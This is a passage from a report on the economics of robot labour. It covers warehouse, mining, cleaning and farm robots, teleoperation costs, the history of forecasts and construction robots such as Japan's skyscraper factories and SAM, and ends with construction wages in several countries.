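| Use | Robots sold in 2024 | Change from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Transport and logistics | 102,900 | +14% |
| Hospitality | over 42,000 | −11% |
| Professional cleaning | over 25,000 | +34% |
| Farming | about 19,500 | −6% |
| Security, search and rescue | 3,128 | +19% |
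| Construction and demolition | not published | +16% |

The IFR calls construction a niche market and leaves it out of its five largest groups, so makers must have reported fewer than 3,128 construction robots, under 2% of the total. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the IFR counts sales, which leaves out machines that a contractor such as Kajima converts for its own use. The Fraunhofer institute that writes the yearbook with the IFR now sees construction robots moving from pilots into everyday use, according to idw's *World Robotics Service Robots 2026* (2026).

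These counts come from a sample of makers that changes every year, and the IFR advises against comparing reports. For example, the 2026 report's growth rate implies about 97,000 transport robots in 2024, while the previous report counted 102,900. Most hospitality robots guide visitors or display information, which involves little physical work.

### Warehouses: moving the shelves to the workers

Most transport robots work indoors. The German engineering association VDMA counted 103,700 mobile robots sold in 2025 to move goods inside warehouses and factories, according to INDUSTRIEMAGAZIN's *World Robotics 2026*.

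The best-known example is warehouse picking, which was reorganised so that robots bring the shelves to the workers. In an ordinary warehouse, pickers walk along aisles and take items off shelves. *Dynamic AGV Task Allocation in Intelligent Warehouses* (2023) puts picking at up to 55% of a warehouse's operating costs, and OnLabor, a blog on labour law, reports that Amazon's pickers often walked 10 to 20 miles a day. In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva, whose low, wheeled robots drive under a shelf unit, lift it and carry it to a picker who stands still.

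The robot follows markers on the floor at about 3 miles an hour, which the consultancy MWPVL compares to walking speed. It saves money because the picker no longer walks and the shelves can stand closer together, since nobody walks between them. Amazon said its newest warehouses held 50% more stock as a result and processed some orders in 13 minutes instead of more than an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon robots speed customer orders but may lead to fewer workers* (2014).

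People continued to do the grasping. The Amazon warehouse that the Los Angeles Times visited held 3.5 million different products, so a robot picking items there would often have to grasp unfamiliar shapes, while a robot that carries shelves lifts the same frame every time. Amazon's newer robot Vulcan, which has a sense of touch, does pick and stow items. But Del Rey (2025) reports in *Amazon’s layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question* that in late 2025 Vulcan worked in only a couple of warehouses and handled only the top and bottom shelves.

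The best figures on cost and staffing come from internal Amazon documents that The New York Times obtained. *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*, a blog post by apicciano, reproduces much of the newspaper's report. Amazon's automation team expected to spend less than $10 billion and save $12.6 billion from 2025 to 2027, and to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people by 2027. If the spending and hiring figures describe the same plan, Amazon would spend at most about $62,500 for each job it avoids, compared with the $200,000 a contractor spends in the base case on two robots to match one worker.

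A warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, uses 1,000 robots and employed a quarter fewer people in 2024 than it would have needed without them. If that ratio applies to its roughly 2,000 staff, the robots replaced about 670 workers. At the starting wage of $19.50 an hour, those workers would have earned $26 million a year, or $26,000 per robot. A robot system that lasts five years and costs 10% of its price a year to maintain would pay for itself at any price below about $87,000. The staff already include more than 160 technicians, about one for every six robots. Because the technicians work in shifts, each must look after more than six robots at a time.

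Amazon says the documents are incomplete and reflect one team's view. But the documents are consistent with a survey by MIT and the warehouse equipment seller Mecalux, which found payback periods of two to three years (Automated Warehouse's *Mecalux, MIT study shows warehouse automation expands the workforce*).

Robots have cut the labour needed per item, but Amazon's US workforce still more than tripled between 2018 and 2025, to almost 1.2 million, because sales grew faster. That growth may be ending, since Amazon's executives told the board they hoped to sell twice as many products by 2033 without adding US staff. At an older warehouse near Atlanta, Amazon planned to process 10% more items with up to 1,200 fewer of its 4,000 workers, which would raise output per worker by up to 57%. It planned to reduce staff by not replacing people who left, not through layoffs.

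The people who remain in warehouses with robots work faster. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports that some had to pick two to three times as many items an hour, so part of the saving comes from people working harder at the tasks the robots can't do. Brad Greenwood, also of George Mason, and two colleagues found 40% fewer severe injuries in Amazon's robotic warehouses than in its ordinary ones, but 77% more minor injuries such as strains.

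### The same job in a hospital

Carrying goods is much harder to automate in buildings that haven't been redesigned for robots. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) models delivery robots that work alongside human porters and call them for help. In the main set-up, the robots made 2.6 deliveries a day and called for help 2.5 times per delivery. Deliveries ran later than with porters alone.

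Adding robots made this worse, and so did making each robot as fast as a person, because both changes led to more deliveries and so more calls for help. Cutting the number of porters in the model to 44 more than doubled the robots' disadvantage, because patients and staff needed the same porters. Adding robots stopped making things worse only when each delivery took very little staff time.

A building site is much more like a hospital than a warehouse. If a robot needs a plumber's help to fit pipes, a shortage of plumbers makes the robot less useful.

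### Cleaning floors, at work and at home

Floor cleaning is the main job of professional cleaning robots. A robotic scrubber replaces the person who pushes or rides the machine, but people still clean toilets, stairs, desks and corners, empty the bins and refill the robot's tank. Because cleaners already use powered scrubbers, the only extra cost is that of making the machine drive itself. Suppose this adds $20,000, spread over five years, plus 10% a year for upkeep, for a total of $6,000 a year. If a cleaner costs $20 an hour, the robot pays for itself when it saves more than 300 hours of work a year, which is less than an hour a day. The floors of an airport or a supermarket take far longer than that to clean. The IFR doesn't count the cleaners these robots replace, so their effect on staffing is unclear.

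Robots are common in homes but do very little of the housework. Consumers bought almost 34.2 million robots in 2025, according to LiveNews.co.nz, about 140 for every professional service robot sold. Robots for domestic tasks such as vacuuming and mowing lawns made up 97% of consumer sales in 2024. Makers reported only 536 robots for care at home that year.

A household has few hours of work for a robot, so the robot has to be cheap. A $300 robot vacuum that lasts three years and saves an hour a week costs about $2 for each hour saved. A $20,000 humanoid that lasts five years would cost about $8 an hour if it did ten hours of chores a week, but $38 if it did only two. Speed matters less in a home than in a business, because the robot can take all day to do the laundry, but reliability matters more, because the owner has to supervise the robot and bought it to avoid the work. Figure's robot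 failed 44% of its attempts to tidy, fold and make beds in unfamiliar homes, so its owner would still have a good deal of work to do.

### Mine trucks

Mining companies in the Pilbara, an iron-ore region of Western Australia, run driverless trucks, drills and trains, and supervise much of the work from Perth, well over 1,000 km away. *Automation and AI Technology in Surface Mining* (2023) cites a report for an intergovernmental mining forum, which found that Rio Tinto's operating costs had fallen by 13% since it adopted driverless trucks, and that those trucks outperformed the crewed ones by an average of 14%.

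Mines automated hauling early because it is simple, constant and expensive. *OpenMines* (2024) puts haulage at up to half of a mine's operating costs, and notes that open pits have good light and nothing to block radio signals. Software assigns each truck to a shovel and then to a place to unload. The mine controls its own roads, so it can keep people and other vehicles away. People still maintain the trucks, plan the mining and handle whatever the software can't.

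A driverless mine truck saves more than the driver's pay. Suppose a truck costs $400 an hour to own and run, and its driver costs another $100. If the driverless truck moves 14% more ore, moving the ore that used to cost $500 costs $351, before the cost of the driverless system. About a third of the $149 saving comes from the extra output. By contrast, SafeAI's loader in Lima lost money because it drove at about half the usual speed.

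The saving on each driver is also unusually large, because companies fly many workers into the Pilbara and house them there, where summer temperatures regularly exceed 40°C. The 13% may include savings unrelated to trucks, and neither figure measures how many drivers lost or changed jobs.

### Farms

Farm robots do best where crops grow in rows or animals can walk to the machine. A milking robot stands in one place, and each cow walks into it several times a day. Weeding robots drive along the rows and remove whatever is not the crop, and occasionally killing a lettuce costs the farmer very little. Soft fruit is harder because a robot has to find ripe berries under leaves and pick them without bruising them.

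Low pay and short seasons make it hard for farm robots to compete with workers on cost. At Virginia's minimum of $15.81 an hour for seasonal farm labour, a robot that works at half human speed, with one supervisor for every four robots, can cost at most $3.95 an hour, excluding supervision. If it works 2,000 hours a year, the whole system has to cost less than about $26,000. If it works only 500 hours during a harvest, the limit is about $6,600.

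The short harvest season may be why sales of farm robots fell in 2024, though the IFR attributes the fall mainly to cultivation and milking machines, which work for more of the year than harvesters do. A harvesting robot that could move from one crop to the next would spread its cost over more hours.

### Remote labour

A company can also use teleoperation for the work itself, with the robot on site and the operator elsewhere. The robot then doesn't need to understand everything it sees, and the company can hire people who can't or won't come to the site. The cost formula still applies, with the remote operator in place of the supervisor. The table uses the base case's machine cost of $15 an hour and a cost of $50 an hour for the worker on site.

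| Operator's cost per hour | Robots per operator | Relative speed | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1 | 0.5 | $130 |
| $10 | 1 | 0.5 | $50 |
| $10 | 1 | 0.7 | $36 |
| $50 | 4 | 0.5 | $55 |
| $50 | 10 | 0.5 | $40 |
| $10 | 4 | 0.5 | $35 |

With one operator per robot, remote labour therefore makes sense only if the operator is much cheaper than the worker on site, or if the site is dangerous or hard to staff. Someone on site also has to pull the robot out if it gets stuck in mud, and the table doesn't include their pay.

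*Human vs. Teleoperated Robots in Vineyard Management* simulates a person and a teleoperated robot doing two tasks: finding and treating diseased vines, and visiting low-yield areas already marked on a map. Earlier comparisons could favour robots by letting them remember where each diseased vine was while the person had to search again. This simulation instead assumes that the person can mark vines with GPS or tape, and it gives both the same best route.

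In the simulation, the person walked at 1.4 metres a second and the robot drove at 0.9. The person finished both jobs 43% to 48% faster, but only 9% to 12% faster when the two moved at the same speed. These speeds were assumptions, so the size of the gap mostly reflects them. The more useful finding is that, in a job that was mostly travel, no other factor changed the result by as much as four percentage points, including the delay on the control link and the robot's tendency to miss hidden targets.

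If the robot takes about 1.45 times as long as a person, it works at 0.69 times the person's speed. To undercut a worker who costs $15.81 an hour, the robot and its operator together would have to cost less than $11 an hour, which is hard to achieve even if the operator's pay is very low. The study bases its case for teleoperation on labour supply, endurance, consistency and safety.

Delay matters far more when the robot has to press on things. If an operator sees and controls a tool with a delay of 0.2 seconds, and the tool moves at 10 cm a second, it travels 2 cm past the point of contact before any correction can arrive. A soft arm, with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, would then push with 20 newtons, but a stiff one, at 100,000 newtons per metre, could push with up to 2,000 newtons, enough to smash a sheet of plasterboard. A remotely operated building robot therefore needs to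 be good at controlling how hard it presses, so that the operator only has to choose where it goes.

Most practical systems already divide the work in a similar way, called shared autonomy. The robot handles routine actions and a person decides what to do in doubtful cases, so one person can look after several robots. The clearest example in construction is the Naruse Dam, where Kajima's controllers each run up to seven trucks.

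Evidence on pay is thin. Local radio station 710 KEEL's report *Automation reaches new heights at the 2.5-million-square-foot Shreveport facility* mentions Amazon workers who monitor robots from remote offices and earn 2.5 times their previous wage. Amazon saves on wages only if each of them oversees robots that do the work of more than 2.5 people at that previous wage. The example suggests that companies don't have to hire low-paid workers abroad for remote work, provided that one person can handle enough machines.

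### A scale of jobs

Four features separate most of the jobs robots took on early from those they took on late. The robot meets the same objects and movements each time, somebody controls its surroundings, it has work for many hours a year, and its mistakes have minor consequences. The table gives each job 0, 1 or 2 points for each feature. The scores are rough judgements, and a difference of one point means little.

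| Job | Repetition | Controlled surroundings | Long hours | Cheap mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving warehouse shelves | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Hauling ore in a mine | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Cleaning large floors | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Picking items in a warehouse | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Digging on a large site | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Driving piles for solar farms | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
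| Marking floors for new walls | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Painting large walls | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Weeding row crops | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Drilling ceilings | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Laying bricks | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Finishing plasterboard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Hanging plasterboard | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Picking soft fruit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Housework other than floors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
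| Plumbing and wiring | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The order roughly matches what robots do on building sites today, with digging, piling, marking and painting well ahead of plumbing and wiring. The main exception is warehouse picking, which scores 6 although people still do most of it, because a zero for repetition is enough to hold back a job that depends on grasping. Bricks, by contrast, are nearly identical, which probably explains why Monumental can sell finished brickwork despite having so little control over the site.

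Contractors can raise some of these scores without better robots, much as Amazon did by closing the aisles to people. A supplier could cut and number plasterboard sheets for each room so that the robot doesn't have to measure and cut, though the frame would then have to match the plan. A contractor could have a robot work on a whole floor at night, when no other trade is there. Renting robots to several contractors would increase the hours each robot works.

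Plumbing and wiring benefit least from such changes. In a renovation, a plumber works in a different cramped space at almost every joint, and a leak that appears after the wall is closed can cost hundreds of times as much as the joint.

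## How accurate were earlier forecasts of robot labour?

Most forecasts of robot labour have come true late or not at all, though a few recent ones were too cautious. Forecasters usually assumed that a robot that succeeded in a demonstration could work every day, that its price was the whole cost of using it, or that workers would stay scarce and expensive.

The most famous forecast made a more basic mistake about what machines would be able to do. Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research who later won a Nobel prize in economics, wrote in *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965) that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do." In 1982, three years before the deadline, American factories had only about 7,000 robots, which mostly welded, painted and moved parts, according to Hunt and Hunt (1983), in *Human Resource Implications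 of Robotics*.

Simon had been more careful in a 1960 paper. According to *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002), he started there from what people and machines are each comparatively good at. His 1965 claim left no work that people would do better than machines. Simon had helped to write some of the first programs that proved theorems, and nobody had yet described Moravec's paradox, so it was easy to suppose that a computer that could do logic would soon be able to lay bricks.

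The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning that workers would have to compete with the equivalent of slave labour, and that the resulting unemployment would be far worse than in the 1930s. He was wrong about cost, because using a robot still means paying people to install and supervise it. In the base case, robot labour would cost $43 per human-equivalent hour even if the robot itself were free.

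### The American robot boom

In the early 1980s, American magazines predicted that the country would need 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990 and that 800,000 people would work in robot production, according to Hunt and Hunt, two economists at the Upjohn Institute in Michigan. Even the most optimistic people in the industry expected only 150,000 robots, so the first prediction implied ten technicians for each robot. In 1989 the surviving American robot makers employed 1,345 people, according to the Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry*.

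The industry's own forecasts were more sensible, but still too high.

| Forecaster | US robots expected in 1990 |
|---|---|
| Hunt and Hunt | 50,000–100,000 |
| Robot Institute of America, the trade body | 75,000–100,000 |
| Paul Aron, Daiwa Securities | 94,000–95,000 |
| Laura Conigliaro, investment analyst | 122,000 |
| University of Michigan panel of experts | 150,000 |
| Joseph Engelberger, head of the robot maker Unimation | 150,000 |

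There were 37,000 robots in 1991 (Associated Press, *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race*, 1991), 53,000 around the end of 1994 (WardsAuto, *Record robot sales*, 1995) and an estimated 158,000 in 2005 (Assembly, *Robotics Industry Had a Record 2005*). The number therefore reached the lowest forecast about four years late and the highest about 15 years late. It grew by a little over 20% a year between 1982 and 1991, while Hunt and Hunt had expected 30% to 40%.

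Some of the plans behind the forecasts relied on robots that did not yet exist. General Motors had 302 robots in 1980, 17 of them for assembly. It intended to have 14,000 by 1990, more than a third of them for assembly. Hunt and Hunt warned at the time that assembly on that scale would need better technology, a different factory layout, or both. Carmakers also cut their robot orders when their sales slowed. GMFanuc, a joint venture of General Motors and the Japanese robot maker Fanuc, lost $90 million of orders, and its own sales hit a low in 1987.

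The forecasters knew that a robot's price is only part of its cost. Hunt and Hunt cite an estimate of $125,000 for installing one robot to load a machine, with the robot itself accounting for less than half. In a $2.5 million welding system with 12 robots, the robots made up a third of the cost or less.

Earlier forecasters seem to have underestimated how cheap American workers would remain. In 1991 Japan had 176,000 industrial robots, nearly five times as many as the United States, though it had about half the population. The Commerce Department says that Japan, Sweden and West Germany developed robots to make up for labour shortages, while American manufacturers had plenty of unskilled and semi-skilled workers who cost less than robots. It also blames overcomplicated American robots, unrealistic hopes for productivity, and old factory machinery that was hard to combine with robots. But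 GMFanuc imported most of its machines from Japan, so buyers in both countries could get much the same technology. The difference in labour costs therefore probably explains more of the gap than differences between the robots do.

### Electricians 15%, roofers 90%

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) made the best-known forecast of the past 15 years, that computers could take over 47% of American jobs. Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model on those labels to score 702 occupations from official job descriptions. Occupations scored lower if they involved creative work, dealing with people, or difficult perception and manipulation, which the researchers measured by dexterity and by whether people work in cramped spaces.

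| Construction occupation | Probability of computerisation |
|---|---|
| Electricians | 15% |
| Plumbers | 35% |
| Surveyors | 38% |
| Carpenters | 72% |
| Painters | 75% |
| Plasterboard installers | 79% |
| Bricklayers | 82% |
| Labourers | 88% |
| Roofers | 90% |
| Concrete finishers | 94% |

None of these trades has disappeared. The construction industry employed 929,760 labourers, 599,700 electricians and 570,980 carpenters in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But employment figures are a weak test of the forecast, because Frey and Osborne estimated whether machines could do a job, not how many people would lose it, and they set no firm date. *Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), from the Washington think tank ITIF, objects that the United States had added 16 million jobs since the forecast. That is better evidence against the popular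 version of the forecast, that 47 percent of jobs would be lost, than against the original.

In *Will AI replace your job?*, a 2025 analysis from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Wynne and Derr made a fairer comparison. They compared each occupation's growth in 2003–13 with its growth in 2013–23 and found no correlation between the scores and the change in growth. Even this is weak evidence about the building trades, because the housing market collapsed during the first decade and jobs would have grown faster afterwards with or without robots.

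The robots now on building sites are a better test, and the results are mixed. Frey and Osborne were right that electricians and plumbers would be among the hardest to replace, and robots have begun to do painting, which they scored at 75%. But they scored surveyors far below roofers, although robots that survey and mark out sites have the clearest cost advantage of any. Surveyors also do legal and mapping work, which those robots don't do. The model did poorly in the middle of the scale, where it scored plumbers and surveyors almost the same, although the researchers had labelled plumbers by hand as not automatable and surveyors as automatable.

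The high scores for other trades depended partly on prefabrication. Frey and Osborne argued that factories could remove the variation from building work so that robots could do it, and noted that prefabrication was already spreading in Japan. In the United States, only about 5% of new homes are now prefabricated. The inputs to Frey and Osborne's model also included how rarely roofers work in cramped spaces, but probably not how much roofs differ.

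Their expectations about robots themselves held up better. They doubted that engineers would fully solve perception and manipulation within a decade or two, and 13 years later engineers still haven't. They also cited a forecast that the price of advanced industrial robots would fall from $100,000–$150,000 to $50,000–$75,000 within a decade. The arms in Voigt and Haddadin's tests cost $30,000 in 2022, including the gripper, so if the machines are comparable, prices fell at least as far as forecast.

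Cheap robots didn't bring the rapid adoption that Frey and Osborne thought most likely. One of their examples was Baxter, a $22,000 two-armed robot that a worker could teach by moving its arms. Baxter could mostly just pick things up and move them, and not many factories found that worthwhile, even at a low price. Its maker, Rethink Robotics, closed in 2018.

### Japan's skyscraper factories

Japanese contractors built the construction robots that others only forecast. From the late 1970s the largest firms, with support from the trade ministry, invested heavily in site robots because labour was expensive and skilled workers were hard to find. *Japan's Skyscraper Factories* (Potter 2021) begins its history of these robots with Shimizu's SSR-1, a 1983 robot that sprayed fireproofing. By the 1990s Japanese companies had developed more than 100 types of single-task construction robot, which finished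 concrete, welded, painted, inspected tiles or placed wallboard.

Many construction robots did their one job very efficiently, but they took a long time to set up and take down, and couldn't reach into narrow spaces. They needed to work without interruption while people kept a safe distance, which held up other workers. When a robot did finish sooner, the next trade often became the bottleneck. Only about a tenth of the construction and building-service robots developed since the late 1970s ever found a market.

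The contractors concluded that they had to change the site to suit the robots. *Prototype Robotics in Construction Industry*, a 1989 paper, argued that the full benefit would come only from redesigning buildings and construction planning around the robots, as manufacturers had done with factory automation. Nearly every large contractor then developed a factory that sat on the building under construction.

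Shimizu's SMART system shows how these worked. A crew built the bottom floors by ordinary methods, then assembled the factory on top. It covered four storeys and kept out the weather. Up to 25 lifts brought up steel beams, concrete floor slabs and façade panels, all made elsewhere. Automated hoists moved each part into place, lasers checked its position, and robots welded the columns and beams. Inside the cover, workers finished the lower floors while the frame went up above them. Jacks then raised the factory by one storey, leaving a completed floor below.

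Obayashi had a similar system called ABCS, and another called Big Canopy, which put up precast concrete buildings under a roof on four steel masts. Taisei's T-Up climbed a steel core that it had built first. Kajima's AMURAD stayed on the ground, built the top floor first, and pushed the building up to make room for the next floor below.

Shimizu used SMART on a bank building in 1991, and contractors used such systems on real projects at least 60 times. Potter reports that the systems cut labour by 20% to 70%, depending on the task. T-Up needed 70% fewer working hours than conventional construction, and Big Canopy put up a floor with a quarter of the labour that a more traditional precast system needed. Shimizu also measured 70% less waste. Most of the figures seem to come from the companies that owned the systems, but they are consistent enough to show that the technology worked.

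Saving labour did not speed up construction much. SMART shortened it by about 15%, but only on buildings tall enough to make up for the time spent assembling the factory, which was typically one month and could be three. Obayashi claimed that ABCS saved two to three months on a 20-storey building and six months on a 40-storey one. Extending those figures in a straight line implies that the saving disappears somewhere below ten storeys. Another system, MCCS, saved no time on an eight-storey building, and most buildings are shorter than that.

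The AMURAD equipment cost too much for the number of buildings it could make. Kajima calculated that it would pay for itself after about eight buildings, which would take at least 20 years. If it had lasted five years, as the base case assumes for a robot, it would have completed two buildings and earned back a quarter of its cost.

Slow building also slowed learning, because these contractors had to wait months or years to see whether a change had worked, while car makers find out within hours. Potter estimates that each attempt cost hundreds of millions of dollars. *One decade of robotics in construction* reported that individual construction robots are also slower and more expensive to prototype than factory robots because they are much bigger. It recommended scale models and computer simulations instead of full-size prototypes.

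The labour shortage then eased when Japan's property boom collapsed in the early 1990s, just as the first systems went into use. Yoshida, writing from inside Shimizu in *Automation and Robotics in Construction. State of the Art in Japan*, conceded that the research had come too late to relieve the serious shortage of the time. Publications about the systems dwindled in the early 2000s, and Potter found no sign that anyone still uses the systems.

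In *A Japanese view on the role of automation and robotics*, Ueno, also from Shimizu, cited a forecast that construction's labour productivity should double by 2010. The forecast was partly a statement of what the country needed, and productivity did not double. *Japan Wants Robots to Help Build Its Skyscrapers*, a later Bloomberg story reposted by CREtech, says that a 30-storey office tower still takes about half a million days of labour and that this figure has hardly changed over the years.

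Shimizu tried again in the 2010s with robots that weld columns, carry supplies and install ceiling panels, but this time the robots had to adapt to the site. BloombergQuint's *The Final Robotics Frontier* (2018) quotes Masahiro Indo, a Shimizu manager who wanted robot arms on a moving platform. Most robot makers told him it was impossible. Kajima's driverless machines at the Naruse Dam are a closer successor to the skyscraper factories, because planners arranged the whole job around the machines. But the dam machines work on repeated layers in one place for years, while a tower crew had to dismantle its factory at the top and start again elsewhere.

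### A century of bricklaying machines

Bricklaying looks even easier to automate than building a skyscraper. The bricks are nearly identical, the movement repeats thousands of times, and the work is hard on the body. Inventors were patenting bricklaying machines by the turn of the twentieth century, including John Thomson, who received an American patent in 1904. These machines ran along the top of a wall, spread a strip of mortar, and set down bricks at regular intervals, but they couldn't sense where the last brick had ended up.

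The Motor Mason of 1967, which never caught on, still worked on this principle. According to The B1M's *A Short History of Bricklaying Robots*, it ran on rails beside the wall and was supposedly five to ten times faster than a person. It also needed a skilled bricklayer to check the work and two labourers to feed and position it. Even at the claimed speed, this crew of three did only about two to three times as much work per person as a bricklayer working by hand, on straight walls with no windows.

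The main obstacle was mortar. It flows when worked and stiffens when left alone, and each batch is slightly different because workers mix it on site. A brick laid on it can sink, tilt or slide. A bricklayer feels this, taps the brick level, and keeps checking it against a string or a spirit level. A machine that can't measure these errors can't correct them, so they add up. If every course is 1 mm too thick, a wall of 40 courses, about three metres high, ends up 40 mm too tall.

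The nail gun replaced the hammer without any sensing because a person decides where the nail goes and a slightly crooked nail still holds. A bricklaying machine has to place the bricks as well as do the heavy work, and a crooked brick spoils the placement of the next one.

Robot arms with sensors arrived in research laboratories in the late 1980s, but most of the wall-building projects avoided mortar by stacking walls dry or using more predictable glues. Few got beyond a description or a prototype.

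SAM (Semi-Automated Mason), made by the New York company Construction Robotics, was the first bricklaying robot to reach the market, in 2015. Its arm sits on a platform that moves along the scaffolding. The arm picks up a brick, coats it with mortar and places it, while sensors correct for the movement of the scaffold. Before the launch, NSPE's *Robot Masons Headed for Job Sites in 2015* (2014) reported the company's estimate that a mason who laid 400 to 500 bricks a day could lay 1,500 to 2,000 with SAM. The B1M later put SAM's output at 3,000 bricks a day, against 1,000 for a skilled bricklayer.

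In *Technology advances of robotics in masonry*, Scott Peters, the company's co-founder, called SAM ready for the market. He thought earlier machines had failed because bricklayers were plentiful, sites kept changing, and masonry was complex. All three still mattered. SAM could not turn corners or finish the joints, so masons did the ends of each wall and followed behind to clean up and sometimes tap bricks level. A technician also had to be on site. SAM struggled to beat people on short walls. On one job the masons unexpectedly changed the brick size, and someone had to redo the digital map SAM used to place each brick.

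SAM did best on long walls. *How robots are changing the construction industry* (Alsever, 2019) describes it working on a naval dormitory in Illinois as big as three football fields. It laid a brick every eight to 12 seconds, and 20 masons worked on the same job. At ten seconds a brick, SAM would need eight hours and 20 minutes to lay the advertised daily maximum of 3,000 bricks, so that figure assumed a full day without stops.

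SAM cost so much that stoppages could easily erase its savings. Construction Robotics sold its machines for $75,000 to $500,000, and SAM was probably near the top of that range. At $500,000, with the base case's five-year life, 10% upkeep and 2,000 hours a year, it would cost $75 an hour. Adding a mason and a technician at $50 an hour each makes $175. At the midpoint of the 2014 estimate, SAM and its mason would do the work of 3.9 masons, who would cost $194 an hour. The contractor would save about 10%, but would lose money if SAM worked only 1,500 hours a year or laid only 1,500 bricks a day.

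The company's technology had been on 165 sites by late 2019, though that count includes sites with a simpler machine called MULE. MULE lifts blocks of up to 135 pounds (61 kg) while a mason guides them into place. It leaves the difficult part to the mason, as a nail gun does to its user, and the bricklayers' union welcomed it more warmly than it had SAM. Construction Robotics later gave MULE more prominence than SAM.

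Among the newer machines, Hadrian X uses glue instead of mortar, while Monumental's robots use mortar and rely on cameras to place each brick.

### From demonstration to deployment

SAM's makers had a working robot but overestimated how much of the day it would operate. Developers of self-driving cars made a similar error on a far larger scale. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, said his 11-year-old son was due to get a driving licence in four and a half years and that the team was committed to making sure he didn't. In 2016 Ford promised to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021, and Lyft's president, John Zimmer, expected driverless cars to provide most of the company's rides within five years.

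A decade later Waymo, as Google's project is now called, has robotaxis in 11 cities, but nobody can buy a fully self-driving car. Understanding AI, which collected these promises, notes that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in the places they serve. So the engineers were right that a car could learn to drive safely. The delay came from legal opposition, from having to deal with rare situations one by one, and from buying and maintaining a fleet.

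The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins say that robot manipulation now feels like self-driving did in 2015. Brooks wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a technology go from a laboratory demonstration to a deployed robot in less than ten years. The comparison with self-driving isn't exact, because a robot that drops a towel hurts nobody, so companies can deploy robots that are less reliable than a self-driving car needs to be. But a half-built house lacks the standard markings and rules that roads have.

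Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, has missed several forecast dates. In April 2024 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors that the company might sell it to outside customers by the end of 2025. That October, Musk promised that the robots would "walk among you" at a Tesla event where several of them served drinks, almost certainly under remote human control, according to Understanding AI. In January 2025 he described an internal plan to build about 10,000 that year and was confident that several thousand would be doing useful work by year-end. A year later he told investors that Tesla's factories were not yet using Optimus in any material way. No outside customer had been able to buy one.

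Consultants made the same leap about construction. In 2018 BCG's *Getting Ready for Robotics in Property Development and Building* predicted that robots would shorten construction time by 20% to 30%, and might disrupt the industry sooner than many expected. Its examples included ten houses 3D-printed in 24 hours, a 57-storey Chinese tower built in 19 days from prefabricated parts, and Hadrian X's claimed speed of eight times a bricklayer's. These are record speeds that leave out preparation, idle days and cost. Eight years later, only about 5% of larger building projects have used robots even in Singapore, where government clients insist on them.

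### Forecasts that were too slow

Recent forecasts of what robots can do in a test have instead been too pessimistic. Holson expected the hardest of his 15 household tasks to take a year or more, but Physical Intelligence did ten of the 15 in three and a half months. Robots have also become much faster runners. The fastest robot at the 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing took more than 20 seconds to run 100 metres, and in 2026 a robot took 8.86 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's 9.58. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI that people, himself included, are bad at judging which robot feats are impressive.

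Both successes came in tests with a clear goal that a developer can work towards directly. Holson's tasks also required only one success, while an employer needs a robot to succeed thousands of times. Physical Intelligence's 52% success rate was enough to beat the forecast but would be far too low for most jobs.

Some cost forecasts have also been too high. Unitree's small humanoids already cost less to make than Bain predicted for 2035, although Bain's forecast was for a stronger machine.

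Frey and Osborne's worst underestimates were in office work. They gave political scientists a 4% chance of computerisation, and sociologists and arbitrators 6%. All three are on a more recent list, cited by Wynne and Derr, of the occupations most exposed to language models. Frey and Osborne gave bricklayers an 82% chance, but bricklayers still lay nearly all bricks.

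## How do wages and labour shortages change the calculation?

Robots pay off sooner where workers cost more. In the base case, robot work that replaces an hour of human work costs $30 for the machine plus half of a worker's hourly cost for supervision, so the robot breaks even where a worker costs $60 an hour. Where a worker costs $80 an hour, the robot costs $70, and where a worker costs $10, it costs $35. Each extra dollar in a worker's hourly cost shifts the comparison in the robot's favour by only 50 cents, because supervision also becomes 50 cents more expensive.

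### What building workers cost

Labour in American construction costs an average of $51.23 an hour, a little below the break-even wage, but that average includes managers. Labourers earned a median of $22.80 an hour in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Construction* page. If benefits add the same proportion to their pay as they do across the industry, a labourer costs about $33 an hour.

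Japan's government surveys building workers' pay every year to price its own projects. The infrastructure ministry's *令和8年3月から適用する公共工事設計労務単価について* (2026) puts the average at 25,834 yen for an eight-hour day, or 38,234 yen with the employer's other costs. At about 155 yen to the dollar, the higher figure is $31 an hour, or $27 without the safety, housing and transport costs that the American figure leaves out.

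Construction firms in Singapore rely on migrant workers and pay the government a monthly levy for each one, S$500 for a higher-skilled worker and S$900 for a basic-skilled one. Suppose a firm also pays S$1,200 in wages and S$500 for a dormitory bed and transport. A basic-skilled worker then costs S$2,600 a month, or about US$10 an hour for 26 eight-hour days. In rural India, a construction worker earned about 400 rupees a day in 2023, according to the Reserve Bank of India, or roughly 60 US cents an hour.

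The last column of the table shows the highest price for the whole system, including set-up, at which the base-case robot would break even. Upkeep is 10% of that price each year.

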